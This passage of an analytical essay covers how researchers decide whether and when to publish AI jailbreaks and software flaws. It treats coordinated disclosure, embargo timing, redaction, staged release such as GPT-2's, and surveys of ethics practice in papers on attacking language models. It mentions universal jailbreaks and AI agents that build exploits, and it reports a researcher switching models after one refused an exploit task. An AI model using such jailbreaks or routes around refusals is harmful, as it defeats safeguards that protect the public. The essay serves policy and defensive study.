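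She can get further by comparing two versions of the release. Suppose she is fairly confident that a description alone would bring at least nine tenths of the benefit, because she can send the program to the companies privately, and she also thinks the program would account for at least half of the extra frauds. Releasing the program publicly would then prevent at most 30 more frauds and cause between 5 and 500. Withholding it would allow a net 25 more frauds at worst, and might prevent as many as 500.

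This comparison is useful even though Pereira's original ranges were very wide, but it depends on her judgement of the two shares, which a colleague could reasonably dispute. It also treats all frauds alike, whoever suffers them, so it doesn't address the deontological objection that Pereira may not endanger one person to protect another.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Whittlestone and Ovadya ask why people who care about both openness and safety still disagree about publishing AI research. They accept that some disputes are about values, since someone who treats openness as fundamental may object to any restriction on principle. But they suspect most disputes come from three kinds of more specific belief.

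Some beliefs in the debate over publication concern risks, both that criminals will misuse a publication and that secrecy will concentrate power. Others concern whether withholding something would reduce misuse. When OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, Zachary Lipton, a critic of the decision, suggested that it was futile or a way to create hype. The claim that it was futile is of this second kind, and evidence can count for or against it.

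The third kind is about future needs. If much more dangerous systems will arrive soon, researchers have a reason to develop careful habits before they need them. Happe and Cito observe that in less than three years language models went from advising people on how to break into computers to doing it themselves. The case for waiting to develop these habits is therefore much weaker now than it was in 2019.

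Whittlestone and Ovadya offer this account as a hypothesis and don't test it on real disputes. One way to test it is to ask whether two people would still disagree if they accepted all the same facts. In the implant case, everybody knows that no attack will happen. The consequentialist and the deontologist still disagree, so their dispute must be about values.

Many disputes about Pereira's program are about facts, such as whether another team will find the same jailbreak within a year and whether the small firm would act without public pressure. Nobody can answer the first question yet. More evidence could bring people closer together on both, but it wouldn't settle the moral question of whether she may put bystanders at risk to warn customers.

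Some of the beliefs that Whittlestone and Ovadya list combine factual claims with value judgments. Two people can agree on how far secrecy would concentrate power and how many frauds openness would cause, and still disagree about which is worse. People may also present a dispute about values as one about facts. A researcher who would publish in any case may prefer to argue that withholding is futile, because that sounds more objective than saying she cares more about openness than about preventing the frauds.

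### How researchers reason in practice

Three recent studies looked at what researchers say about ethics in their papers. Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers that the four leading computer security conferences published in 2024 and found no discussion of ethics in 839 (73%). Of the other 315, 270 had a section on ethics. Only 159 papers discussed the balance of risks and benefits, and 36 mentioned the Menlo Report by name.

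The 73% figure overstates the neglect, because many of those papers were theoretical or proposed better designs, and reported no specific flaws. Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 (88%) discussed ethics, compared with about 21% of the other papers. Researchers seem much more used to explaining how they treated participants than how their results might affect people outside the study.

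Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 security researchers. Most took a consequentialist approach to ethics. One spoke of "balancing potential harm with a potential positive impact", and another said that refusing to do a little harm for a lot of good could be unethical. The researchers often relied on instinct and experience, and most had no formal training in ethics.

Several of the 24 researchers interviewed had given up projects for ethical reasons. One had wanted to replicate sophisticated cyberattacks, and another had rejected ideas that involved deceiving online criminals. These decisions were about whether to carry out a study rather than whether to publish one. The clearest example of withholding results came from a researcher who had examined companies' questionable marketing claims. The researcher kept the findings private, even though they were true, because they would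 damage the companies' business. This protected the companies' sales but left customers without the information. All 24 had agreed to an interview about ethics, so they probably care about it more than most of their colleagues do.

Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacks and defences in language technology security, the field that includes Pereira's jailbreak. Of these papers, 41 did not discuss ethics, and only 37% mentioned possible misuse.

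Researchers disagreed in these papers about what could do harm, which makes harm difficult to minimise. Some who proposed defences wrote that nobody could misuse them, while others warned that criminals could study their defence to get round it. None of the 80 papers reported that a vendor had been told about a flaw before publication. Many tested older models that anyone can download, where a warning may have seemed pointless, but some tested newer commercial models, including OpenAI's. A few researchers may have warned a vendor and left it out of the paper.

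Happe and Cito's study examined the most openly offensive work of the three. Its current version covers 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, each presenting an agent that uses a language model to break into computer systems. A criminal who obtained such an agent could use it against anyone.

| What the paper contained | Papers out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for the experiment itself, such as an isolated network | 49 (91%) |
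| Any statement about ethics | 37 (68%) |
| Recognition that the work could serve good and bad ends | 31 (57%) |
| A separate section on ethics | 20 (37%) |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 8 (15%) |
| An explicit weighing of harm and benefit, with a decision | 4 (7%) |
| Code withheld or restricted for security reasons | 4 (7%) |

The researchers took good care to keep their agents from escaping the laboratory, but much less care over what would happen after publication. They released the code in 39% of the papers and printed the offensive prompts without the full code in another 11%. Nine papers described deliberate ways around a model's safeguards, and none of the nine mentioned reporting them to the company that made the model. Another 43% of the papers didn't state whether the code was available. Some of these researchers may have withheld it for safety without saying so, in which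 case the 7% recorded as withholding it for that reason is too low.

Lent and colleagues would judge some of this restraint differently. They found that 36% of the papers in their sample provided no usable code, and they counted this as a failure because defenders need code and have less time than criminals to rebuild it. Happe and Cito, by contrast, count withheld code as a protection if the authors gave security as the reason. The two positions partly overlap, since Lent and colleagues recommend releasing code only "when appropriate" and ask authors who don't release it to explain why.

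### Do ethics statements change decisions?

Happe and Cito found that 70% of the 27 papers with released code or prompts recognised that the work could serve bad ends, compared with 44% of the 27 papers without. If writing about ethics made researchers more cautious, one might expect the opposite.

The figures fit the suspicion that some authors decide to release their work first and write the justification later, but they don't show that writing about danger makes people careless. Researchers who release a tool have more to explain, so they may write more about its dangers. Many who kept their code private may have done so out of habit or for commercial reasons, and felt no need to discuss misuse.

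Only 7 of the 31 papers that recognised the danger reported a concrete measure against misuse, compared with 1 of the 23 that didn't recognise it. The difference is encouraging, but with so few papers it could easily be due to chance.

All three studies looked at published papers, which is a serious limitation for this question. If a researcher abandons a project for ethical reasons, there is no paper to count. The interviews suggest that this happens, but they can't show how often. Some interviewees also worried that compulsory ethics sections would become standard text that authors copy from one paper to the next.

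Kohno and colleagues suggest a procedure that could make it harder to write a statement after the fact. A researcher lists everyone her decision could affect and what each of them could lose. For each of her options, she then notes the benefits and harms to each person and the rights that option would respect or violate. She does this once assuming that attackers appear and once assuming that they don't.

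If Pereira did this before choosing what to release, her list would include people who are easy to forget, such as those a criminal might rob using the fourth company's model. She could also write down in advance what conditions would persuade her to withhold the program, and show them to a colleague who has no stake in the paper. A reader of her ethics statement could then check whether she had kept to those conditions.

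Several leading security conferences have adopted stricter ethics rules for 2026. Most of the papers that Happe and Cito studied are older than those rules, so repeating their count in a few years may show whether the rules changed practice across the field. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will change much, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing the danger without reducing it. If the later count finds more ethics sections but no increase in measures against misuse, their doubt will have been justified.

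## Telling the vendor first: delay as a compromise

One concrete measure against misuse is for a researcher to tell the vendor about a flaw first and the public later. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. Many also say "responsible disclosure", a term that Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, dislikes as morally loaded. The procedure normally has five steps:

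1. The researcher reports the flaw to the vendor privately, with enough detail for the vendor to reproduce it.
2. The vendor confirms that the flaw is real and works out how much damage it could do.
3. The vendor builds a fix and tests it.
4. Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it confidential until the fix is out or an agreed date arrives. This period of secrecy is the embargo, and it begins with the report.
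5. The researcher publishes, and the vendor credits her with the discovery.

The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) describes a private report as a head start. Nobody has broken in yet, so the maintainer has time to check the problem and decide what to do.

### The bargain behind the embargo

Valsorda, who once led the security team for the Go programming language at Google, recalls that well-meaning researchers who reported flaws often used to face legal threats or prosecution. He says the full disclosure movement, whose members immediately published flaws in full detail, taught the industry how unreasonable those responses were.

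In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports her discovery to the vendor and temporarily keeps it from the public, in exchange for a prompt response, credit, and a promise, at least implicit, that the vendor won't retaliate against her. CERT/CC, the American centre that passes reports on to vendors, has arranged such embargoes since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, call the result a "hard-won compromise" after a long struggle between researchers and vendors.

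The bargain needs a time limit, because otherwise a vendor could keep a researcher silent indefinitely by not finishing the repair. The best-known limit comes from Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used products, including those of other companies. Willis (2025), a member of the team, explains its "90+30" rule. The vendor has 90 days to fix the flaw, and if it does, Project Zero waits 30 days after the fix is released so that users can install it. A flaw fixed on day 50 becomes public around day 80, and an unfixed flaw becomes public on day 90.

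The deadline protects users because it puts pressure on the vendor and limits how long users can remain unaware of a danger. It also protects the researcher's freedom to publish, because the vendor can't block publication by asking her to keep waiting. She doesn't have to prove that the vendor is acting in bad faith or guess whether it will fix the flaw promptly. If the small firm in Pereira's case still hasn't answered after 90 days, she can publish without knowing why.

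Any fixed number of days is somewhat arbitrary. Under a 90-day limit, a vendor that needs 100 days leaves its users exposed to a public flaw for ten days. An earlier version of Project Zero's rule let the two sides agree on a different date, according to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. Openwall, which hosts a private mailing list for the makers of Linux distributions (ready-to-install versions of the Linux operating system), allows an embargo of at most 14 days. Three embargoes that ended in February and March 2026 lasted between 11.7 and 14.2 days. Distributors can usually work faster than an original vendor because they mostly package repairs that others have written.

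Delaying publication protects people only if someone can fix the flaw and the fix ends the danger. It also works only if few other people know about the flaw during the embargo and the fix reaches users before attackers learn enough to exploit the flaw.

All of these conditions seem to have held in a case from the summer of 2026. Researchers at Zenity Labs found a critical flaw in OpenAI's ChatGPT Workspace Agents. OpenAI had dealt with the flaw by 8 June, and The Hacker News' *ChatGPT AgentForger Flaw Could Deploy Rogue Workspace Agents via a Phishing Link* (2026) reported it in late July. Because OpenAI runs the product on its own servers, a repair reaches every customer at once, without a download. But this flaw was in the software around a model, and the conditions are harder to meet when the weakness is in the model itself.

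### Can anyone repair a model?

Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, examine how well telling the vendor first suits machine learning. Because a model's behaviour comes from its training data, there may be no faulty line of code to correct, and any repair may be partial, expensive or both.

They give the example of a competition to make image classifiers resist slightly altered pictures. The winning entry trained on more than a billion images, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 79% to 62%. Altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time. A vendor that adopted this fix would have a model that made far more mistakes in everyday use and remained open to attack. In another case, OpenAI noticed a bug in its language model GPT-3 but decided it wasn't serious enough to justify retraining the model, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million.

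A repair can also make a different attack easier. Training a military vision system to resist attempts to hide a tank may make it easier to cause the system to detect tanks that aren't there. So even when a vendor has a patch, it may be wiser not to use it.

Lohn and Hoffman conclude that many machine learning systems will remain vulnerable in ways their vendors know about. They compare these systems with software that its maker no longer supports. Britain's National Health Service was badly exposed to the WannaCry attack of 2017 because it still relied on Windows XP, for which no patch was available. The British government doesn't disclose flaws it finds in unsupported software, or in software that is vulnerable by design, because it sees no benefit in fixing one flaw among many. Lohn and Hoffman warn that the same reasoning could leave users of machine learning unaware of the risks they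 are taking.

One proposal is to inform users as well as vendors, and to explain how users can limit the damage without waiting for a patch. For example, a phone's owner can switch off face recognition, and an engineer can add a second sensor that doesn't depend on the first. This undermines the case for a long embargo when no fix is coming, because the vendor can't use the extra time and users could have used it to protect themselves.

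The argument works well when the person who receives the warning is also the person in danger, as in ordinary software, where the potential victim usually decides whether to install the patch. It works less well for a jailbreak on a model that anyone can download. Pereira's fourth company could release a repaired version, and an honest business running a chatbot on the model might install it. A criminal running his own copy would keep the old version because the jailbreak works on it, so even a long embargo would not make that copy safe.

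Two of Lohn and Hoffman's other expectations don't fit jailbreaks well. They thought that a flaw might affect only one user, since a phone learns to recognise one person's face. They also thought that most published attacks on machine learning were too unreliable to be much use to criminals, so they recommended that researchers release working ones to help security teams test their systems. Both expectations were reasonable in March 2022, when many of the best-known attacks altered pictures. But millions of people now use the same few chatbots, and Pereira's program works on four of them. The advice to release working attacks depends on the attacks being unreliable, so it doesn't support her.

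A flaw that carries over between models also makes the embargo harder to manage. Suppose one large company blocks Pereira's jailbreak after two weeks and the other needs ten. If she publishes as soon as the faster company has finished, she exposes people to crimes committed with the slower company's model for eight weeks. If she waits for every company, she will never publish, because the fourth can't act. She could set a single deadline for the companies that can, but the delay wouldn't protect the people at risk from the fourth company's model. She can protect them only through her choice of what to leave out.

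### Blocking a whole class of jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic about repairs, writing that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers before release. Google has argued that reporting programmes are the wrong answer to jailbreaks because such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

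If they are right, a private report can help a company stop far more than the single attack it describes. Pereira could send each large company a few dozen of her prompts, and the company could use them to recognise thousands of variations that she never wrote. It could put a separate filter in front of the model instead of retraining it, which would avoid most of the costs that worried Lohn and Hoffman.

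But a filter that blocks every variation in a test may not stop a person who keeps trying, as Nasr and colleagues showed with the twelve defences they broke. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves report that a study by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public, so blocking one class would leave the others.

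An imperfect filter can still justify an embargo. If it stops people who would have copied Pereira's prompts from a website, it prevents most of the extra danger her paper creates, because a criminal who could get round it could probably have devised a jailbreak anyway. The two large companies can reasonably ask her for a few weeks to build such a filter. A filter promised by the fourth company would protect the public much less, because anyone who runs the model on his own computer can leave it out.

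### Thirteen broken defences

Researchers sometimes give advance notice for a reason unrelated to patches. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) studied thirteen methods for making models resist altered inputs, all recently presented by other researchers at leading machine learning conferences. Almost all of those researchers had tested their own defence with attacks designed specifically to defeat it, but Tramèr and colleagues got round all thirteen.

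Tramèr and colleagues contacted the inventors of all thirteen defences before submitting the paper and offered to share their code or examples of successful attacks, so that the inventors could check the claims. One team didn't reply to the original message. The others all acknowledged that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues then published a detailed account of how they had developed each attack and released the code for all of them.

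The paper mentions no embargo and no patches. The inventors couldn't have issued a patch in the usual sense, because their method didn't do what they had claimed. Few people outside research were likely to be relying on such new methods. The notice gave the inventors, who knew their own defences best, a chance to find a mistake in the attack. Twelve acknowledgements make the results much more convincing than the attackers' word alone.

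Full release was also easier for Tramèr and colleagues to justify than it would be for Pereira. They wanted to teach other researchers how to test a defence properly, which they couldn't have done by announcing only that thirteen defences had failed. They used only tools already well known in the field, so the code gave a capable attacker little new. Pereira could copy the first half of their procedure by asking the companies to confirm her results, which would strengthen her paper even if they never fixed anything.

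### A policy that separates two kinds of flaw

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to set out when researchers should tell the vendor before publishing. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026, divides flaws into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.

Transluce counts a flaw as a security vulnerability if it is clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable, criminals could soon do real harm with it, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. Most such flaws are traditional ones, such as a way into private data, but a small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards also count, including universal jailbreaks. Transluce will generally tell the developer before publishing, and generally won't delay publication more than 60 days after that unless the developer is honestly trying to fix the flaw and both sides agree to wait.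 If the flaw may affect other companies' models, Transluce may tell those companies too.

Transluce decides case by case whether to give developers any notice of behavioural flaws, such as flattering users, deceiving them, or responding badly to someone in a mental health crisis. It asks whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it within a reasonable period, and whether secrecy would help the public in the meantime. News that a chatbot encourages delusions helps parents and patients choose a safer product and is of almost no use to criminals, so delaying it would mainly protect the developer.

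Pereira's universal jailbreak would count as a security vulnerability in the two large companies' models, and each company would have about 60 days. The fourth company's model is harder to classify. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as an example of a vulnerability, but its definition also requires a feasible fix, and nobody can fix the copies already in use. A separate exception is more helpful here because it allows Transluce to withhold details that would mostly benefit malicious people, especially for models with downloadable weights that nobody can feasibly patch.

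Another, more doubtful exception lets Transluce skip notice to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a promise not to punish researchers, or that has a record of retaliating against them. This gives companies a reason to behave well, and it spares a researcher from having to warn a company that might then sue her. But Pereira's small firm has no security staff and quite possibly no policy. If she skipped the warning for that reason, its customers would lose the protection, though they did nothing wrong. The exception is optional, and it makes more sense for a company that threatens researchers than for one that hasn't yet written a policy.

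### When many people find the same flaw

An embargo also assumes that few other people know about the flaw. This was never certain, and by 2026 several researchers thought it was no longer true, because AI tools can now search software for flaws quickly and cheaply.

The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a critical flaw in an online store in April 2026 and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He asked how many others had found the flaw without reporting it. The vendor had evidently not repaired the flaw when he found it, so the vendor wasn't using the time that the people who reported it earlier had given it by not publishing.

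One store can't show how often this happens, and a flaw that eleven people report is likely to be one of the easier ones to find. But other projects have seen something similar. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone. The project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month in the summer of 2026. Craig-Wood says that about 75% of the recent reports contained something worth looking at. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that two security teams, Calif and Wiz, independently found the same serious flaw in PHP that year. Calif had used one of OpenAI's models.

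Not every apparent rediscovery is independent. *Linux kernel* (Obenour, 2026), an exchange about a group of related flaws in the core of Linux, reproduces a comment by the security researcher known as Solar Designer. He suspected that one team had based its "rediscovery" on somebody else's public posting, and he got no answer when he challenged the team about it. If people count copies as separate discoveries, they will conclude that secrecy is useless, even though the copies depended on somebody having already disclosed the flaw.

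Frequent rediscovery makes a long embargo riskier, but it doesn't automatically make a short one better. Suppose a criminal has a chance *q* each week of finding a flaw independently. The chance that he has found it within *n* weeks is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 1%, he has about a 12% chance of finding the flaw during an embargo of 13 weeks, or roughly 90 days. If *q* is 10%, he has about a 75% chance. (These percentages are invented.)

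Even with *q* at 10%, a shorter deadline helps only if it makes the vendor work faster or if users can protect themselves once they know about the flaw. If the vendor needs eight weeks to build a fix regardless of the deadline, waiting carries a 57% chance that the criminal will find the flaw before the fix, but publishing after two weeks reveals it to him six weeks before the fix. Rediscovery is therefore a much stronger argument for fixing flaws quickly than for publishing them early.

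For jailbreaks, the number of people who know a particular attack matters less than the number who have any attack that works. Pereira may be the only person with her few hundred prompts. But if a criminal can assemble another universal jailbreak from public techniques, her silence protects people from him only if her version is easier to use or keeps working longer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report large numbers of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models, which suggests that a criminal could have found another one for some models but not for others.

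### When the fix gives the flaw away

A patch for open-source software is public, so anyone can compare the old code with the new and find the flaw. Attackers have always done this, but it used to take an expert days or weeks, which gave users time to install the patch. The Decoder reports that Anand used a language model to build a working exploit from a published patch for React, a popular tool for building websites, in 30 minutes. He is an experienced researcher and was working on one set of patches, so 30 minutes isn't an average. Even so, a company that installs updates once a month can't count on patching a flaw before attackers can exploit it.

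The most widely discussed example is Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws that together let someone with ordinary access to a Linux computer take complete control of it. Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, found them in April 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026) says an earlier discovery, Copy Fail, inspired him to look for similar flaws. He reported both privately at the end of April. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), he also sent patches to a mailing list for Linux developers, and on 7 May he gave the details to the distributors' private list.

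The distributors had agreed to an embargo until 12 May, but it lasted only hours. On 7 May a third party published details of one of the flaws, with a working exploit. Kim then released his full account with the distributors' agreement, before they had patches ready. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Microsoft soon saw limited activity that might have involved either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail, whereas The Decoder says Microsoft confirmed active exploitation within 24 hours.

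The Decoder also attributes the broken embargo to people who had discovered the same class of flaw independently. But SiCk (2026), who was involved, writes in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that he built his exploit from the public fix. He says he had no contact with anyone inside the embargo and didn't know that a date had been set. Another researcher had already remarked in public that the fix resembled the one for Copy Fail. James (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, thanked SiCk for correcting the record and added that the case shows how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits.

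SiCk had an obvious reason to deny breaking an embargo, and his account covers only his own exploit. But if it is true, Dirty Frag is poor evidence that secrets can no longer be kept. The fix dated from 5 May, two days before the distributors heard the details, so the embargo covered information that a skilled reader could already work out from the fix. Telling the distributors before the fix became public would have prevented that two-day gap.

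Rushing a fix can also be dangerous. Schaumann (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, quotes a message from Kim saying that the fix of 5 May accidentally activated another flaw, which remained exploitable for about nine days. If Kim is right, more testing during the embargo might have prevented this, but it would also have left the original flaw unpatched for longer.

### When a rumour is enough

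Attackers may not even need the patch. Willison reports that Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, noticed suspicious requests arriving at a website about ten minutes after developers shared a fix for discussion. Madhavapeddy took this as a sign that automated programs are monitoring public code. The attempts to break in failed, and their timing doesn't prove that the shared fix prompted them.

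Madhavapeddy tested the idea himself. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as saying that his AI agents found the flaw when he told them only roughly what it was about, and that he could have exploited it well before the public patch. When Anthropic's model Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. A vague warning that would once have been harmless can therefore be an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense.

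This makes it harder to warn people during an embargo. In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing, within about a week of each report, the vendor that received it, the product concerned and the date the 90 days would end. Willis explains that the team wanted to shorten the "upstream patch gap". A chip maker may have a fix ready long before the phone makers who use the chip add the fix to their products, and phone makers who see an early notice know to ask for it. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, said he had mixed feelings about the change.

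Willis said that the notices contain nothing that would materially help anyone find the flaw. That was easier to believe in 2025, before Madhavapeddy's experiment. How much a notice helps depends largely on how precise it is, since the name of a large product leaves far more code to search than a description of the kind of mistake to look for. Project Zero evidently still thinks the notices are worthwhile. Its *Reporting Transparency*, updated on 3 November 2026, lists flaws that Project Zero reported to Apple on 30 October, identifies the affected parts only in broad terms such as "macOS Frameworks", and gives a deadline of 28 January 2027.

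When a large company that runs its model on its own servers adds a filter against Pereira's jailbreak, it publishes no code for an attacker to compare. The attacker can tell that the old prompts have stopped working, but not why. The evidence from React and Dirty Frag therefore applies much more to the fourth company, whose users can all compare the repaired version with the old one. A rumour could harm either kind of company. If Pereira announces during the embargo that one unusual way of phrasing requests defeats four chatbots, someone else may find that phrasing by the evening.

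### Shorter embargoes, no embargoes, or larger ones

Anand concludes that the 90-day deadline no longer works. He wants vendors to treat every critical flaw as an emergency as soon as it is reported, and researchers to press for shorter deadlines. This is sensible for a vendor that can repair a flaw in days but has been taking months because nobody objected. It could do harm where the work really is slow. A phone maker can't ship a repair that the chip maker hasn't finished, and a volunteer with 40 reports to read can't treat all of them as emergencies. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which describes a programme to help volunteers write patches, similarly argues that discovering a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and that many maintainers have more reports to handle but no more time.

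Valsorda used to tell new members of his team that security reports deserved special treatment, because the researcher was offering rare insight and the secrecy needed to get a fix out first. He now thinks both are worth much less. He argues that language models are as good as almost any security researcher, and that attackers can run them too. The hard part is working out which of the many possible flaws are real, and a stranger's report helps little with that. He had recently objected when the curl project, which makes a download tool, suspended security reports for a month, but he found that he no longer had an argument against it.

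He concedes in a footnote that not everyone can run such models yet, though he expects freely available ones to catch up within one to three months. A more serious difficulty is that attackers, by his own account, probably also struggle to tell real flaws from false alarms. If they do, publishing a confirmed report identifies one real flaw for them from a long list of doubtful ones. Confidentiality still protects users from that, even if every attacker has the same list.

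OpenAI has proposed making the embargo more elaborate instead of abandoning it. It had published rules in June 2025 for reporting flaws that it finds in other people's software, in OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025). After a two-month effort to deal with the flaws in PHP, it set out a plan for critical flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz describes five stages:

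1. The maintainers, the researchers and a few technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways round it.
2. Organisations that protect many users get a head start. A hosting company might test a temporary defence, for example.
3. The group brings in government agencies.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
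5. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

Whether an organisation hears about the flaw early would depend on how many people it protects, how much time it needs, and whether it can keep a secret. Each would get only the information its task requires, and the maintainers would make the final decision. The group would reconsider its timetable if the flaw leaked, attackers began to use it, or a public patch revealed it.

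Under the plan, distributors would hear about a flaw before the patch went out, which would address the weakness that SiCk's account reveals in the Dirty Frag embargo. But each additional organisation that is told could leak the flaw, and Madhavapeddy's experiment shows that even a careless hint matters. OpenAI acknowledges that limited details can reveal a flaw. It has asked maintainers and researchers how to weigh early warning against the risk of leaks, and how long an embargo should last, so the plan doesn't yet settle the question on which Anand and Project Zero disagree.

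OpenAI designed the plan for ordinary software, and its policy for technical vulnerabilities excludes jailbreaks, which it asks people to report through other channels. The plan would be hard to apply to Pereira's discovery in any case. PHP has maintainers who can decide when everyone hears about a flaw, but her jailbreak affects four competing companies, none of which has the authority to set a date for the rest.

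## Publishing part of the work: redaction, staged release and restricted access

No single date suits all four companies, so Pereira can't protect everyone by waiting. But she can choose what to release as well as when. Redaction means cutting the dangerous details out of a paper. In a staged release, the researcher publishes the work in steps and watches what happens after each one. With gated access, she gives the sensitive parts only to people she has checked or who have accepted conditions.

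### Eight grades of availability

Hagendorff lists eight grades of availability, from the bare idea to a ready-made product. He doesn't say whom each grade excludes, so the last two columns below are estimates for a typical attack paper. Each row assumes that the reader also has everything in the rows above it.

| What the reader gets | Attackers who still can't use it | Researchers who still can't use it |
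|---|---|---|
| The bare idea | Those who couldn't devise a method themselves | Anyone who wants to check the claim |
| A concept paper, explaining the principle | Those who can't turn a principle into a method | Anyone who wants to check the figures |
| Pseudocode, an outline of the program that a computer can't run | Those who can't program | Those with no time to write their own version |
| A detailed paper, with settings and measurements | Those who can't program or follow a technical paper | Those who need the original data to explain a different result |
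| The training data | Those who lack the skill or computers to train a model | Small groups with the same problem |
| The trained models | Those who can't write the code around them | Those who need to see exactly what the original program did |
| The source code | Those who can't install and run it | Very few |
| A ready-made product | Almost nobody | Almost nobody |

A researcher can also make a release harder to use without moving to a lower grade, for example by leaving out the settings she ran her code with or the comments that explain it.

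Hagendorff's order suits a text generator better than a jailbreak. Hagendorff puts data in the middle of the scale. Pereira's few hundred prompts are data, but a beginner can paste one into a chat window without any code, so for a jailbreak the prompts belong near the ready-made product on that scale. Pereira should therefore judge each item by what a stranger could do with it.

Redaction also excludes people who lack the skill to fill in what was removed, and a criminal may have more of that skill than a student who wants to check the result. Gated access instead depends on who people are, which is closer to what Pereira wants but harder to establish.

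### GPT-2 and Grover

The best-known staged release began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the release and the reasons for it. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others by e-mail and automate abuse on social media. It first released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released the version with 355 million parameters in May, the one with 774 million in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November.

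OpenAI expected the larger versions to be more dangerous, and thought a delay would give researchers time to study the risks and the public time to become more sceptical of what it read. Some critics thought the delay was futile. Researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington, who had built a fake news generator called Grover, argued for releasing such models. They had found that a generator is good at recognising its own writing, and the largest Grover model spotted text from Grover models with 92% accuracy. They reasoned that defenders therefore needed large generators too. They released Grover in steps themselves, though Hagendorff notes that the Allen Institute also offered a website where anyone could create fake news on any topic.

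By November the critics had proved partly right. The two Brown University students had already released their own version of GPT-2, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that motivated people could reproduce the work even if OpenAI never released it. But not everyone who replicated the model released it. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich who also replicated GPT-2, dropped his plan to publish after talking to other researchers.

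OpenAI monitored websites and forums where people organised disinformation and hate campaigns, and found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no significant attempt to do so. The people discussing it showed little technical understanding, and Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage had attracted them. If so, the publicity about GPT-2's dangers was an attention hazard.

This evidence can't show whether the staged release prevented misuse or whether few people wanted to misuse GPT-2 anyway. Hagendorff also doubts that the monitoring was reliable, because it could detect mostly public plans. Solaiman and colleagues accept that they could have missed skilled groups such as those working for governments.

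The evidence on the Grover team's argument is more informative. OpenAI built a detector from RoBERTa, a language model that isn't designed to write text. The detector recognised the full GPT-2's writing with about 95% accuracy, and this kind of detector did better than one built from a GPT-2 model of similar size. So defenders may need samples of a generator's writing more than the generator itself. OpenAI had published samples from all four versions of GPT-2 in May, six months before it released the largest.

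Detectors built from released samples can be less accurate if a criminal trains the generator further on his own material, which changes how it writes. When OpenAI did this with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simpler detectors fell to 76%. Defenders who have the model can prepare by producing altered samples of their own, which gives some support to the Grover team's argument. All the GPT-2 figures come from a report led by OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that its policy had been sensible.

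Early access for outsiders also produced useful evidence. OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the larger models, in some cases under a legal agreement. Researchers at Cornell picked the most readable fake news stories from each version and asked people to judge them. People found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, compared with about 75% for both larger versions, which was similar to the score for real *New York Times* articles. The final release therefore seemed to add little danger, which supported going ahead with it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it quickly picked up the ideology, which OpenAI could not have learned by watching forums.

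A staged release can also end early if someone leaks the part being withheld. In 2022 Stability AI at first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted computers. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the model's weights leaked 12 days later.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest of four sizes to the largest. Pereira could also release her jailbreak in stages, starting with the finding, then the explanation, and later any prompts that the companies have blocked. She would learn less from each stage than OpenAI did, because she has no staff to watch for misuse and nobody can monitor how people use private copies of the fourth company's model.

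### What researchers now withhold

Researchers who attack chatbots now often state what they have released and withheld. The statements in three recent papers show how much practice varies.

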